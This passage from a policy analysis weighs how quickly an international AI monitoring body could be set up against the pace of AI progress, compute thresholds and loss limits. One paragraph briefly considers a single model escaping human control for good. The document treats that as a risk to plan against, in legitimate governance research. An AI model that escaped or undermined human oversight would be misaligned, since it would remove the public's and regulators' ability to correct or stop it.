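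A stall can also be permanent. India never accepted its stations, and the IMS was built without them. The treaty body could also start without one of its largest hosts, though the gap in its coverage would be much larger than the one in the IMS. The small group needs both the United States and China, because it would have nothing left to compare if either withdrew.

### How far AI would move in that time

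AI progress during the wait can be roughly measured in model generations. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) infers a gap of five to six months between two recent base models at OpenAI (a base model is trained to predict text and then refined). If a generation lasts six months, first service would take about five generations for the small group and about ten for the treaty body. Formal acceptance would take 13 for the small group and 17 for the treaty body. If a generation lasted a year, these numbers would halve, but first service from a treaty body would still come about five generations after the talks began.

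It is harder to say how much capability each generation of models adds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the METR trend accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024, which implies a doubling every five months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

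Over the small group's 29 months, task length would grow about 18-fold at the slowest of these rates and 150-fold at the fastest. Over the treaty body's 62 months, it would grow about 460-fold at the slowest rate and 46,000-fold at the fastest. Both rates fit recent history, but their results after 62 months differ by a factor of a hundred, so extrapolation is of little use beyond the first two or three years.

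The measure has other limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can mark them. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

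*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. With exponential growth, that gap amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months to three years. If the gap stayed the same, practice would lag behind the benchmark by about the time the small group needs to start work. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case governments have more time than the benchmark suggests.

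OpenAI's own data, however, suggest that progress in pretraining has recently sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, tested on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

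It is too early to assume that this will continue. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Broader indices of ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others from producing longer answers.

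The most important possibility for a slow institution is that AI may now be speeding up AI research. Each generation would then arrive sooner than the last, and a count of ten generations could be far too low. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. That advantage had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Yet the models' final scores showed no such acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. Each run was also limited to 40 hours on an H100 chip, far less than a real training project uses.

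METR looked for the same effect inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

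The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, when the company began training its models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. On this view, each company's rate of progress jumped once and then held steady. Epoch AI's data fit the first half of this explanation, since its index of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. Six months per generation is a fair assumption for several years if nostalgebraist is right, but only for the near future if METR is right.

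Leaders of Google DeepMind expect human-level AI before a monitoring body would be working under most versions of the estimate. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that his co-founder provisionally puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at 65%. The small group's middle date for first service falls within Hassabis's range, and the treaty body's falls more than two years after it. Only the small group's low case, December 2027, falls before Legg's date.

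Hassabis and Legg each run or helped found a company that sells AI, which is a reason to discount their forecasts a little. To measure how large that discount should be, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had been too cautious, and professional forecasters and the public even more so. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. Benchmark scores and revenue are easier to predict than AGI, so this record doesn't show that Hassabis or Legg is right, but it does suggest that planners should not dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship.

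### How a fixed compute threshold ages

How quickly a fixed compute threshold weakens depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a run that stays exactly at the threshold is as capable as one that would have needed this many times the threshold on the day it was set:

2^(t ÷ h)

The table uses an illustrative halving time of 12 months. The last column continues an earlier example, in which 5,000 H100 chips pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. The column shows how many of the same chips could later produce an equally capable model, also in about two months.

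| Milestone, middle case | Months | Model generations | Growth in what the threshold lets through | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, first service | 29 | 5 | 5 times | 940 |
| Treaty body, first service | 62 | 10 | 36 times | 140 |
| Small group, formal acceptance | 78 | 13 | 91 times | 55 |
| Treaty body, formal acceptance | 101 | 17 | 340 times | 15 |

A satellite might detect the original 5,000 chips, but a cluster of 140 draws less than 0.2 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary office building. With a halving time of six months, the 36-fold growth by the time of the treaty body's first service would be almost 1,300-fold.

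Lowering the threshold would catch more models, but as training runs grow, regulators would have to supervise an increasing number of ordinary developers. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest run could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 20,000 times the European threshold, and therefore expects thresholds to rise so that they catch only a few frontier systems. Raising them would keep the regulator's workload manageable but exempt models that would have caused widespread alarm a few years earlier.

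Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving developers' models a broad set of ability tests and having an expert panel move the threshold when a model matches the previous best with less compute. They point out that the European Commission can already update its figure without a full vote in Parliament. An AI monitoring body would need a similar power from the start. If every change needed ratification, at the treaty body's middle value of 27 months, each new threshold would let through almost five times as much as intended on the day it took effect.

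Some researchers at the companies would rather limit loss than compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a common measure for developers and safety standards. Under the plan Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would promise not to cross a loss limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A loss limit would go out of date more slowly than a compute limit because it tracks the results of training rather than the inputs. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss for that reason.

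However, loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. The gap was mostly because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. A limit on loss would push companies towards that stage. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into units in different ways. Inspectors could measure loss only on models they had been shown, so a loss limit would not reveal hidden models, and inspectors would still have to count chips.

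### Whether a slow body is worth building

In the 2024 paper, Belfield describes four institutions, among them a joint Western project to develop AI. Belfield writes in the abstract that such institutions may take "years or decades" to build, "but progress is incremental and evolutionary", and adds that the first steps have already been taken. The timescale is drawn from the history of nuclear energy, and Belfield meant the remark as encouragement. People who think monitoring will come too late sometimes quote the phrase "years or decades", but it refers to the four institutions together and is not an estimate for a monitoring body.

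The pessimists have better evidence than that quotation. If the middle values are right, a treaty body would start work more than two years after Hassabis's window ends. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, less than a year away. The means of control may also weaken. Ansari warns that hardware monitoring is feasible only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as it takes to develop the monitoring hardware. Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made big clusters unnecessary.

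How much a late start matters depends on the kind of danger one expects. If a single model could escape human control for good, a monitoring body that started work the following year would be useless. If each generation of models brings new risks of misuse, accident or military surprise, a body that missed ten generations could still help with the eleventh. Someone unsure which is true should want both the body and other protections that do not depend on it.

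A partial system also becomes useful long before formal acceptance, as the test-ban network did. Starting a register of AI chips early has another advantage, because each year without one adds that year's production to the chips that someone will have to track down. This is a good argument for starting the register now, though a register alone cannot enforce a limit on training.

A negotiated slowdown could also narrow the gap by slowing AI development. If developers added Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to every six-month generation, the treaty body's 62 months would span seven or eight generations instead of ten, and the small group's 29 months would span three or four instead of five. That would be a modest gain. Halving the pace of progress would help more, but companies disagree about whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*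 (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

This plan is somewhat circular, because states would be unlikely to trust a slowdown that nobody could verify, and the slowdown is supposed to provide the time to build the verification. Starting with small promises would make this problem easier to solve. Companies could publish their loss figures and accept outside evaluators for a year or two while inspectors learned to count chips. Cheating in that period would gain a rival a few months, which governments might tolerate, but they would be much less likely to tolerate the same uncertainty about a long halt.

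Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to be less alarmed by this comparison. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations, because companies have to redesign their work and regulators and courts have to approve new uses. If they are right, ten model generations may pass while society absorbs only two or three, and an institution that takes five years to set up is less late than it looks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can mark and its performance on open-ended ones, which is consistent with METR's results on judgement.

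Their argument is convincing for most economic effects, but it applies less well to the dangers that an AI monitoring body would exist to prevent. A government could use a new model for cyberattacks without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. AI companies also start using new models in their own research within weeks, and they have few of the habits that slow adoption elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Stronger defences against cyberattacks would be valuable whether monitoring arrived in 2029, in 2032 or not at all.

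### Whether AI could speed up the work

An AI monitoring body could hand some of its work to AI, which the negotiators of 1996 could not do, and much of what it has to build is software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs that it found. A separate program can check such proofs mechanically. This kind of work used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

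Machine-checked proofs suit a body whose members distrust each other. Both sides would want to know that the software in a neutral data centre releases only the result. With such a proof, China would not need to trust an American company's model, or the United States a Chinese company's, because each could run the checking program itself. Both would still have to agree on what the software should guarantee and trust the chips it runs on, which the proof does not cover.

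The estimate shows how much this could save. Suppose AI halved the time for technical development and for testing.

| Middle case | Formal acceptance without AI help | With both stages halved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | 101 months | 92 months | 9 months |
| Small group | 78 months | 59 months | 19 months |

The treaty body saves time only on testing, because its legal work takes longer than the research anyway. The date of first service does not change in either case. AI could help draft and translate agreements, but drafting did not delay ratification of the test-ban treaty.

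Halving may also be too optimistic. METR (2026) collected companies' and researchers' own estimates of how much AI had raised their productivity. These ranged from about two to four times, but the reports behind them came with strong cautions. One company said its staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, which is a poor measure of research. Models also remain weak at designing evaluations, and deciding how a determined state might fool an inspection is a similar kind of work. The same tools would help that state look for gaps. An AI monitoring body should expect AI to shorten its programming much more than its testing.

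### The Guterres call

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that a first step could be to agree on shared safety measures, a system of evaluation and minimum requirements for independent oversight (reported in most detail in The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*). The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

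A year is enough to agree on a political text. The Barbados summit issued a call to action, and the signatories of the Paris Call had agreed on theirs two weeks earlier. A binding treaty with inspections would take longer. Even the low estimate for that stage, based on a deal among seven governments and the European Union, is 20 months. Checked data would arrive within a year only under the low estimate for the small group, which assumes that Washington and Beijing agree in eight months.

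Guterres asked for a framework, though, and did not promise a working inspectorate. If governments signed a binding agreement by November 2027 and the later stages took their middle values, the treaty body would reach first service in May 2030, after 12 + 27 + 3 = 42 months. That is 20 months sooner than with ordinary negotiations. If they signed a non-binding declaration, they would still have to negotiate the right to enter AI data centres, and most of those 20 months would be lost.

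It is also unclear who will press for it, because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. In September President Trump had American executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, which gives little reason to expect Washington to invite foreign inspectors soon. The UN has a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a new international scientific panel. Neither can carry out inspections, but they could use the year to settle which chips and sites a register should list. Governments could also begin paying for the technical research, which takes three years on the middle values, with or without a treaty.
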